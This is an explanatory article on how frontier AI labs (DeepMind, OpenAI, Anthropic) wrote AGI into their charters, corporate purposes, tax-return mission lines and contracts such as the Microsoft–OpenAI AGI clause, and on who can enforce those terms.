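# AGI in the charters, mission statements and contracts of frontier AI labs

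## What AGI means, and what charters and contracts can bind

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds humans across most kinds of cognitive work. There is no agreed test for it, and its exact meaning varies between texts. Since 2010 the leading AI companies have nevertheless written the term, or a close substitute, into the documents that govern their money and control. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, set out to "solve intelligence". OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015, made its mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, wrote of advanced AI instead. From 2019 Microsoft's commercial agreement with OpenAI also included an AGI clause, which would reduce Microsoft's rights if AGI was reached. In April 2026 the two companies removed AGI from the revenue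 terms.

Businesses rarely write contracts about something that nobody has built and nobody can quite define. Scholars of science and technology would ask whether AGI is a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared and institutionally backed vision of a desirable future that people expect to reach through technology. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term in 2009 to explain why the United States and South Korea had taken different paths with nuclear power. Many people shared a vision of AGI before any company adopted it. It is less clear whether the labs' charters, mission statements and contracts gave that vision institutional force, and if so, what kind.

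### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland drafted in 1997 for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud argued that self-replicating factories and human-level machines could set off an arms race too fast for nuclear deterrence to contain. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can learn and apply general knowledge, and could serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise require human thinking. They did not have to be conscious or work like a brain. Gubrud cared about whether they could replace human brains in general, because a state could then run its mines, factories and battle plans without people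 who tire or refuse.

The phrase did not catch on, and a second group later came up with it independently. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011), Ben Goertzel recalled that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities and could not settle on a title. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. Goertzel emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The obvious alternative, "strong AI", implied that every existing program was "weak". Philosophers also already used it for the thesis, named and attacked by John Searle, that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. By then the new name had a following, with a yearly research conference from 2008. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010.

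Goertzel openly acknowledged the weaknesses of the name "AGI". No real system is completely general, and Legg and Marcus Hutter had collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. These weaknesses, which hardly matter in a book title, matter a good deal once someone's rights depend on the term.

### Ability, output or somebody's decision

One way to decide whether a system is AGI is to test it for the abilities of a human mind. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and AGI requires 100%. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023)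 scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, but both scored zero for long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that the score does not directly predict automation or economic effect.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a public statement of principles, defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that this wording leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours worked or wages paid, and each reading might give a different date for AGI's arrival. The Charter's wording also includes physical work, such as plumbing, while the working definition in METR's *AGI*, a short survey by an independent group that evaluates AI systems, covers only non-physical work, at an expert level and including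 projects that last months.

Some economic definitions of AGI are based only on results, not capability. METR lists two such thresholds, $100 billion in profits and world economic growth of 10%. A profit test is attractive because an accountant can check the figure. But profit also depends on prices, costs and competition, so a very capable system would fail the test if its maker sold it at a loss, and a mediocre one might pass if it had enough paying customers.

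A charter or contract can also leave the definition of AGI vague and name who will decide when it has been reached. AGI has then arrived when a board or panel declares that it has, much as a building may count as finished when the architect certifies it. This can settle a dispute that no measurement would settle, provided both sides accept the decider. But the people who know most about a system usually work for the company that built it.

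Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on which of these approaches is used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that generative AI is already AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The paper compared the claim with several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only a definition based on task performance supported it. Google DeepMind's scale of AGI levels, psychological test batteries and measures of how efficiently a system learns new skills did not. Economic definitions gave no verdict because there was too little evidence that machines were replacing labour. The individual verdicts deserve little weight, since one author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and the evidence is already old. The paper's broader point, that people can agree completely on what a system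 does and still disagree on whether it is AGI, is more durable.

### Who can enforce a mission

A sentence about AGI can be a legal duty or a piece of publicity, depending on the document around it.

| Document | Who can enforce it | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | Stockholders; for a charity, the state attorney general | Vote of directors and stockholders; in a nonprofit without stock, normally a majority of the governing body |
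| Nonprofit purpose and charitable trust | State attorney general | The board can amend the purpose, but earlier gifts must still serve the earlier one |
| Public benefit purpose | Stockholders above a minimum holding | Vote of directors and stockholders |
| Voluntary charter | Nobody, unless a contract adopts it | The company rewrites it |
| Mission line in a tax return | The tax authority, for accuracy only | New wording in the next return |
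| Licence agreement | The parties | The parties agree an amendment |
| Securities filing | The securities regulator and investors, if it misleads | A later filing |

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs how they set and change their corporate purposes. Founders create a corporation by filing a certificate of incorporation with the state, and the certificate must state the corporation's purpose. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* lets a company later change its "corporate powers and purposes" if the directors propose it and the holders of a majority of the voting stock agree. A nonprofit without stock, such as the one at the head of OpenAI, needs only a majority of its governing body unless its certificate requires more.

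Charity law makes it hard for a nonprofit to abandon its purpose. *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), an open letter against OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control of its business, relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case. The court held that those who control a charitable foundation have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". The letter also cited the rule that a charity may use contributions only for the purposes for which it received them, and OpenAI had raised $130.5 million from donors. A board that amends its nonprofit's purpose may therefore still have to use earlier donations for the original one.

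The public is the beneficiary of such a charity, and the state attorney general acts on the public's behalf. Section 12598 of the California Government Code makes the attorney general primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts and for making charities comply with their articles of incorporation. These powers gave OpenAI's regulators influence over its plans. Delaware's attorney general announced no objection to a new structure only after more than a year of review, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but the nonprofit kept control in the final version.

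A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI's business became one in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a PBC as "required to advance its stated mission". The requirement in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* is weaker. Directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in the certificate. They owe no duty to the people the benefit is meant to reach. A balancing decision satisfies their duties to the company and its stockholders if it is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

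Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and together they must hold at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. OpenAI valued a 26% stake in its business at about $130 billion in October 2025, which makes 2% worth roughly $10 billion. Very few investors could bring such a case against an unlisted OpenAI, but an ordinary fund could after a listing. The letter's signatories objected that stockholders also have the most to gain from putting returns first. OpenAI's eventual structure partly addresses this objection, since its nonprofit foundation appoints the PBC's directors and can replace them at any time.

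A voluntary charter has no legal means of enforcement of its own. OpenAI's Charter declares that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", a term from trust law, but it gives humanity no right to sue. A contract can give a charter some force. *Not for Private Gain* recounts that when OpenAI first took in investors, in 2019, it announced that all of its investors and employees signed agreements putting the Charter ahead of their own financial stake. OpenAI could cite those agreements if a disappointed investor complained, but outsiders could not use them to enforce the Charter if OpenAI itself neglected it.

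Tax returns and securities filings bind an organisation to accuracy and little else. American charities describe their mission each year in a tax return, Form 990, which an officer signs under penalty of perjury. The Internal Revenue Service can penalise a false return, but nobody can go to court to make a charity follow the mission stated there, and the charity may state a different one the next year. These statements are useful mainly as dated evidence of how an organisation described itself. Securities filings carry more legal risk, because investors can claim damages for material misstatements. Even so, a company that tells investors it will put safety before profit has promised only that the statement was not misleading when it was made.

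A licence agreement is usually the most precise of these documents, and often the least public. The parties can sue to enforce it, but they can also agree to drop any of its terms. Aguilera Briones points out that a government may have to live with the consequences of a verdict on whether AGI has been reached, but has no say when two companies revise the threshold.

### Definition, decider, consequence

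An AGI term in a contract has no effect without a definition, someone to decide whether a system meets it, and a consequence if one does.

In a hypothetical licence, a laboratory called Alder licenses its models for ten years to Birch, a software company. One clause defines AGI as a system that can do 80 of 100 listed office jobs at least as well as the median worker. Alder's board decides, in good faith, when a system has reached that mark. From that day, Birch keeps the models it already has but receives no new ones.

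In the fourth year, Alder's latest model can do 83 of the jobs. The board declares AGI, and Birch loses access to the best product on the market. Birch can complain to a court that the tests were too easy or that the board acted in bad faith, but its position is weak because it agreed to let Alder decide. If the definition had instead been $50 billion in yearly profit from Alder's models, the same model would trigger nothing until profits reached that level, and Birch, which sells the models, would have some influence over when that happened. If the jobs test stayed but three outside experts applied it, Alder would have to persuade people with no stake in the answer, and the companies would argue over who appoints them. If the only consequence of declaring AGI were a slightly lower royalty, neither company would have much reason to fight over the declaration.

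Omitting the definition, the decider or the consequence from an AGI clause is worse than choosing it badly. Without a definition, AGI means whatever the board thinks it means. If the clause names no decider, a judge may have to rule on what counts as general intelligence. A clause with no consequence works only as a mission statement. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI and promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, but it does not name anyone to judge whether a project is close enough.

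The Microsoft–OpenAI agreement had all three parts, and the companies kept changing them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) compares the successive wordings. A reported profit figure replaced a description of ability, an expert panel gained the power to check OpenAI's declaration of AGI, and from April 2026 OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were to continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

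## DeepMind from 2010: solving intelligence, and the terms of its sale to Google

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis gave a talk called "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI" at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. DeepMind first appeared in public as a logo on his opening slide. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a video-game designer before taking up neuroscience. The conference was for people who expected self-improving AGI to set off an intelligence explosion. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), an investigation for The Economist's magazine *1843*, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, mainly to get one minute with Peter Thiel, the investor who funded the conference.

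Thiel had told the 2009 summit that his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long. He invested £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised. Hassabis had a business plan, in which computer games would pay for the research, but Thiel's known interest was in AGI itself. Hassabis officially founded the company that November, with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman as co-founders.

### What "solve intelligence" meant

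Hodson writes that from its founding to 2019, DeepMind's mission was always to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis gave Fortune the same account in a later interview. Both accounts are retrospective, so they are better evidence of the founders' ambition than of the exact words they used in 2010. Hassabis used the full line in public soon after the sale to Google, in a talk at a Google event quoted by IBTimes UK. He also described DeepMind there as "a kind of Apollo Programme mission for AI" with more than 100 research scientists.

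For Hassabis, solving intelligence meant working out how the brain accomplishes tasks and writing software that could teach itself by the same methods. In the 2010 talk, he rejected two older approaches. Researchers who tried to write down every rule of thought had not got the results they wanted, and those who tried to copy the brain's physical networks were, he argued, studying the wrong level of the system. DeepMind would instead borrow the brain's methods, such as replaying experiences during sleep to draw out general principles. This suited reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial, error and reward. As for "everything else", Hassabis told the Observer newspaper that AGI would master cancer, climate change, energy, genomics, macroeconomics and financial systems.

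Legg's idea of intelligence was mathematical and did not depend on the brain. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure adds up the reward an agent can expect in every environment that a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler environments. Nobody can calculate the total exactly, but an agent counts as more intelligent if it does well across more kinds of problem. Legg also forecast AGI in blog posts by extrapolating progress in computing power and algorithms. In Harry Stebbings's interview *Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis recalled that the founders had expected AGI to take around 20 years from 2010.

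Suleyman worked more on the second half of the mission. In 2016 he set up DeepMind Health, which built a program called Streams to warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse.

DeepMind's mission set a goal but did not specify who should benefit from AGI or limit who could own it. A company that built AGI, cured cancer with it and kept all the money would have fulfilled that mission. OpenAI, whose founders were motivated partly by fear of an AGI under DeepMind's control, later made AGI's benefits part of its mission. At DeepMind, any limits on ownership and use had to come from the contract with Google.

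### What Google agreed to in 2014

Google confirmed in January 2014 that it was buying DeepMind but would not give the price. Payne (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*, cited the technology site Re/code's figure of $400 million, while Hodson put it at $600 million. Hassabis later told Fortune that Facebook (now Meta) had offered more. He had spent much of 2013 negotiating terms under which DeepMind would have Google's money and computers but operate as a separate entity.

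The best-known of these terms was an ethics board. According to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021), publicity about the acquisition emphasized Google's promise to set up a board to ensure the technology was used fairly. Neither company made clear what the board could do or who sat on it.

Hodson reported a much stronger arrangement. A person familiar with the deal said that in the year before the acquisition, DeepMind and Google had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior London barristers. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it was created, and Google could not take control of that technology unilaterally. A second source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement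 and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

If Hodson's source was right, DeepMind had an AGI clause about five years before OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft included one. The reported agreement named the Ethics Board as the decider and gave the board, rather than Google, control of the technology. Hodson's account doesn't define AGI, a gap that would have mattered in a dispute because Google could have argued that any valuable system fell short of AGI and was an ordinary product. The contract is not public, and Hodson's claims about its existence and legal force rest on one anonymous source.

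The ban on military use is somewhat better supported. In the TIME profile *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame*, Perrigo (2025) described a clause in the 2014 deal that explicitly prohibited military applications. Perrigo wrote that this protection had "quietly disappeared" after several corporate restructurings, and that Google was selling AI systems developed under Hassabis to armed forces, including Israel's. The wording of this clause is not public either, but Hassabis answered Perrigo on the record and did not dispute that DeepMind had once refused military work. He said DeepMind had changed its position because the world had become "a much more dangerous place", and denied trading the principle for Google's computing power.

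Some commitment on weapons outlasted the clause, at least in the eyes of staff. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes spending several months in 2026 trying to stop Google from signing an unrestricted military AI deal and to make the laboratory keep "its existing commitment against supporting killer robots". Nearly all the senior and respected people the employee appealed to declined to act. The 2014 clause would have been a stronger basis for objecting, but only for a party to the contract, and once Google owned DeepMind outright, it in effect controlled both sides.

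### The attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind's health work was an early test of its oversight arrangements. Because the Streams app needed patients' records, Suleyman appointed an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology. In 2016 he promised that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". Google announced its own health division in November 2018, and news came five days later that DeepMind Health would move into it. The partner hospitals had three days' notice. DeepMind said that contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent and that the change did not allow Google to use the data in other products.

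People familiar with the panel told Hodson that Mike Bracken, a member, had already resigned in December 2017 because he thought it was mostly window-dressing. By their account, Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director and Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it did not recall this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, defended it as "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected, since members had no duty of confidentiality and could say what they liked. Both descriptions may be accurate, because the panel could criticise DeepMind in public but had no vote on whether Google absorbed the division.

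The founders meanwhile wanted a different legal structure for the whole laboratory. In May 2021, according to The Verge's summary, Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal that Google had ended years of negotiations and that DeepMind had told its staff in late April. The founders had proposed, among other things, a legal structure like a nonprofit's. People familiar with the plans said the founders reasoned that a single company should not control an AI as powerful as the one they were researching. Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had put in. DeepMind had lost £282 million in 2017 and £477 million in 2019, and much of its income came from work for other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent.

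DeepMind described the episode more mildly. A spokesperson said the company had "explored different structures within the Alphabet group" to support its "long term research mission to solve intelligence", and that it had operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support. Olson also reported that a separate board, "staffed mostly by senior Google executives", would now oversee DeepMind's work. This was the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board. Olson did not say what had become of the Ethics Board of 2014.

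This campaign is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Hodson's story, because founders who already had a binding right to keep AGI out of Google's hands would have had less need of a nonprofit. The agreement may have been weaker than the source believed. It may also have been sound but too narrow, since it covered only AGI and gave the founders no power over the many useful systems DeepMind would build first. The founders would also have needed somewhere to take the technology and a way to replace the money and computers that Google supplied.

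### From solving intelligence to benefiting everyone

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) presented the merger as an attempt to keep up with competitors.

DeepMind's stated mission has also changed since May 2021, when its spokesperson still gave it as "to solve intelligence". Google DeepMind now describes itself as "working to ensure AI benefits everyone and helps solve the biggest challenges facing humanity". When Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the unit in August 2026, he told staff that "our mission to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity does not change", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

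The change was more gradual than those two statements suggest. When DeepMind was still a separate unit, an undated recruiting page on the careers site Escape the City already used the version "Solve intelligence. Use it to make the world a better place." Hassabis (2019), in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, wrote of answering the world's biggest questions "by understanding and recreating intelligence itself". After the merger, the official wording no longer mentioned recreating intelligence and focused mainly on the benefit. Hassabis still uses the older line when telling the company's history.

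Unlike "solve intelligence", the newer wording includes a promise of benefits, but it came after the founders had lost the argument about control. Google DeepMind is part of a company that answers to its shareholders. The nonprofit structure that the founders wanted might have given a regulator grounds to hold the laboratory to a public purpose, as charity law does with OpenAI's parent, but nobody can do that on the basis of the sentence on Google DeepMind's website.

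DeepMind may have lost more of its independence from Google in August 2026, when Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took charge as a senior vice-president reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), three anonymous engineers said the lack of a new chief executive meant that Google was partly absorbing the laboratory. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". In Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026), a Google spokesperson disputed this and said that London remained central and DeepMind kept its research autonomy.

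Hassabis has also proposed a standards body, outside any one company, to which the leading laboratories would show new models up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a 2026 commentary, argues that such a body would also need the backing of a government regulator.

### Levels of AGI

DeepMind had worked towards AGI for thirteen years before its researchers published a detailed scheme for recognising it. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and colleagues, replaced a single threshold with a grid that classifies systems by performance, measured against people, and by generality. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

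| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online crowds of paid human workers |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers | None |
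| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

From level 2 upwards, a system is compared with people who have the relevant skill, so one that translates Japanese is compared with people who know Japanese. A general system reaches a level when it meets the threshold on most cognitive tasks, even if it is far better or worse at some. In 2023, ChatGPT could write a competent essay but still ranked as "Emerging" overall, because it was below the median skilled adult in most fields.

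Morris and colleagues judged systems by what they can do, regardless of how they do it or whether anyone has deployed them. They argued that requiring deployment would bring in legal and social obstacles unrelated to a system's ability. Their approach rules out profit or economic growth as a test. They also rated autonomy on a separate scale, from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent, because people may choose to give a very capable system little freedom.

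The grid is more precise than "most economically valuable work", but it leaves a similar gap. The paper does not list the tasks that make up the "wide range", and it describes the qualities of a good benchmark without supplying one. Two competent assessors could therefore choose different tasks and put the same model on different levels. This ambiguity is tolerable in research because the scheme has no contractual effect, so no money or control changes hands when a system moves up a level. Nothing in the reporting on the 2014 agreement connects it to the scheme.

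Google DeepMind has since used both simpler and stricter definitions of AGI. In April, Google (2025) defined it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", without setting a percentile. The technical paper announced with that definition, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, covers a more capable system, the fourth level of the 2023 scheme, renamed "Exceptional AGI". Google DeepMind (2025) also described an internal AGI Safety Council led by Legg.

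### Legg's minimum and Hassabis's higher bar

Legg used a more recent scale with fewer steps in Google DeepMind's December 2025 podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, where he separated "minimal AGI" from "full AGI". Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Full AGI can do everything human minds have achieved, including the work of the greatest scientists and artists. Legg noted that current systems are uneven, with superhuman knowledge and command of language but weaknesses in visual understanding and continual learning (learning after training). A model can therefore be far ahead of most people on average and still fall short of minimal AGI because it lacks one ordinary ability.

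In the same podcast Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI within a decade.

Hassabis reserves the term AGI for something much closer to Legg's full version. He told Perrigo in 2025 that a test might be whether a system could come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had, or could devise an important new mathematical conjecture as well as prove an old one. His AGI must have the full range of human cognitive abilities, so a system that cannot keep learning would not qualify. In January 2026, in Kantrowitz's interview *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, he said that continual learning "has not been cracked yet".

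His dates are correspondingly later. In 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, and told Stebbings that the founders were still "pretty much on track" with their original estimate of around 2030. According to Axios, he wrote to staff in August 2026 that AGI felt "close at hand". Much of the gap between the two men's forecasts comes from their definitions, since Legg's decade for full AGI ends at about the same time as Hassabis's range. A system that could do any ordinary office worker's thinking, and learn a new job as readily, would meet Legg's minimum, but Hassabis would not call it AGI if it could not produce a theory like Einstein's.

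## OpenAI's founding papers and its 2018 Charter

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would get start-up-like pay if it worked. *Not for Private Gain* notes that Google's DeepMind was the only major company explicitly trying to build AGI at the time.

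### The plans of 2015

A month later Altman sent Musk a plan for a laboratory that would "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". According to *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), The Verge's guide to the exhibits in Musk's later lawsuit, a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

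Unlike DeepMind's mission, the plan dealt with who should own AGI, but it left control to a handful of people Altman had picked. In October he suggested a Safety Board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November, in an email that OpenAI (2024) published, he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general, includes the bylaws. They have headings for membership, directors, committees, officers and grants, but none for the release of technology.

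Musk's emails show that he objected to DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He proposed the name "Freemind" for the new laboratory because it suggested the opposite, digital intelligence that everyone could use. In February 2016 he guessed that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, but might not pass 50%.

In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit company, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to their co-founder Elon Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis could create such a dictatorship, but they also worried that the structure Musk wanted would let him become a dictator himself.

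OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015. Its goal was to "advance digital intelligence" in whatever way would probably do the most good for all of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The announcement stayed close to Musk's draft, and Musk told Altman that its "whole point" was "to attract top talent". OpenAI would pay less than its competitors, so it needed to give researchers another reason to join.

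### When AGI entered the certificate of incorporation

OpenAI now describes AGI as its mission from the beginning. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), it told California's attorney general that its founders had "adopted the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity". It cited its 2018 Charter for the mission's wording. The Verge's list of exhibits includes articles of incorporation with a filing date of 8 December 2015 and the purpose "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", which appears to confirm OpenAI's account.

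The certificate that OpenAI gave California in August 2017 has the same Delaware filing date but states a different purpose. The corporation was to pay for AI research and for developing and distributing AI technology, and would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The certificate does not mention AGI. California's form required all amendments as well as the original, so the 2015 wording was probably still in force.

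*Not for Private Gain* takes the AGI purpose from amended articles of 23 April 2020. The new wording therefore seems to have entered the certificate after August 2017 and by 23 April 2020, most likely on that day. The trial exhibit was probably a restated certificate. Delaware requires a restated certificate to give the date of the original filing, which would explain why the later text has a 2015 date.

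The amendment gave OpenAI a much larger task. OpenAI could have fulfilled its original purpose by making grants for useful AI research, but now it had to ensure a good outcome for all of humanity, even if another organisation built AGI. The amended text also allowed OpenAI to conduct research itself, and it replaced the aim to "open source" technology with an aim to "distribute" it. OpenAI had told the Internal Revenue Service in 2016 that regularly sharing its research was "central to the mission", according to the Associated Press article *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. Gifts made before the change stay tied to the original purpose, so the date of the change affects what OpenAI owes its early donors, of whom Musk was the most prominent.

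### The mission line in the tax returns

OpenAI's yearly tax returns contain a separate series of mission statements. Willison (2026) extracted them and tracked the changes in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*.

| Return for | Mission line |
|---|---|
| 2016 | To "advance digital intelligence" to benefit "humanity as a whole", without a need for financial return; to help the world build safe AI and share plans openly |
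| 2018 | Drops the community and the open sharing of plans |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | To "build general-purpose artificial intelligence" that benefits humanity; OpenAI itself will develop and deploy safe AI |
| 2022 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2023 | No change |
| 2024 | To "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and nothing else |

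The loss of "safely" attracted the most attention. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, spotted it and, in *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, linked it to OpenAI becoming a more profit-focused business. The word was only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, although all the earlier ones mentioned "safe" AI technology. After Ebrahim's article, Fortune (2026) incorrectly reported that the word had been in every previous filing.

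The timing somewhat supports Ebrahim's interpretation. Altman signed OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), the return for 2024, on 17 November 2025, about three weeks after OpenAI completed its restructuring. But the new line matches the purpose in the certificate, which was more than five years old by then, so OpenAI may have copied its legal purpose instead of paraphrasing it as before. The amended certificate mentions "efforts to safely develop and distribute such technology", but only as something the corporation may support.

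OpenAI removed the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" in the same edit. This is arguably the bigger loss, because the phrase had appeared in every tax return since 2016, including those OpenAI filed after it took on investors.

The mission stated in the returns also changed, from building AGI in 2021 to 2023 to ensuring that it benefits everyone in 2024. Brockman had drawn this distinction in 2019, telling an interviewer that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI". OpenAI's 2025 letter to California blurs it again, at one point describing the mission as "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity". If a rival built AGI first, OpenAI would have failed in a mission to build it, but could still succeed in a mission to make sure that AGI goes well, by helping the rival.

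### The Charter's four principles

The Charter adopts Brockman's position. OpenAI first published it in April 2018, according to Willison (2026). It commits OpenAI to try to build safe and beneficial AGI directly, but OpenAI will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome". Altman said in 2018 that OpenAI had made the Charter public "so the public would hold us accountable".

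Under the Charter's principle of broadly distributed benefits, OpenAI promises to use any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". OpenAI itself decides how much concentration is undue. It also expects to need "substantial resources" and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among staff and stakeholders.

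Under the Charter's long-term safety principle, OpenAI commits to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to persuading other developers to use that research. The principle also includes the stop-and-assist clause, in which OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

The Charter also calls for technical leadership. It says OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. But staying at the frontier makes OpenAI another competitor in the race it is worried about. The stop-and-assist clause is meant to resolve this conflict by having OpenAI try to lead until a trustworthy project is closer to AGI, and then help that project.

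The Charter's principle of cooperative orientation covers working with other institutions and providing "public goods", which in 2018 included publishing most of OpenAI's research. OpenAI said publicly that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. Less than two years earlier, it had told the tax authority that sharing research was central to its mission.

OpenAI has since given the Charter some legal support. Its *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a contract with investors, opens with a notice that the mission and the Charter's principles take precedence over any obligation to make a profit. In October 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, conditionally agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. One condition in his *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is that the new public benefit corporation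 (PBC) "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission".

*Update* (2026), a review of OpenAI's compliance by Not For Private Gain, the campaign behind the open letter, treats this as a duty to adopt the Charter. The memorandum's description of these as principles the company "will use" could support that reading, but in that sentence OpenAI clearly promises only to publish a document.

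In April, Altman (2026) set out newer principles in *Our principles*, which now compete with the Charter. In June, OpenAI (2026) told policymakers that "five core principles" guide its work, including democratization, empowerment and resilience. In *Their principles*, the blogger caput counted twelve mentions of AGI in the Charter and two in Altman's text, and noted that Altman's text left out the stop-and-assist promise. OpenAI has kept the Charter on its website, so it has not formally withdrawn any of it.

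### The definition, phrase by phrase

OpenAI's 2025 letter to California repeated the Charter definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Each phrase in the definition can be read in more than one way, although the definition sounds more concrete than "human-level intelligence".

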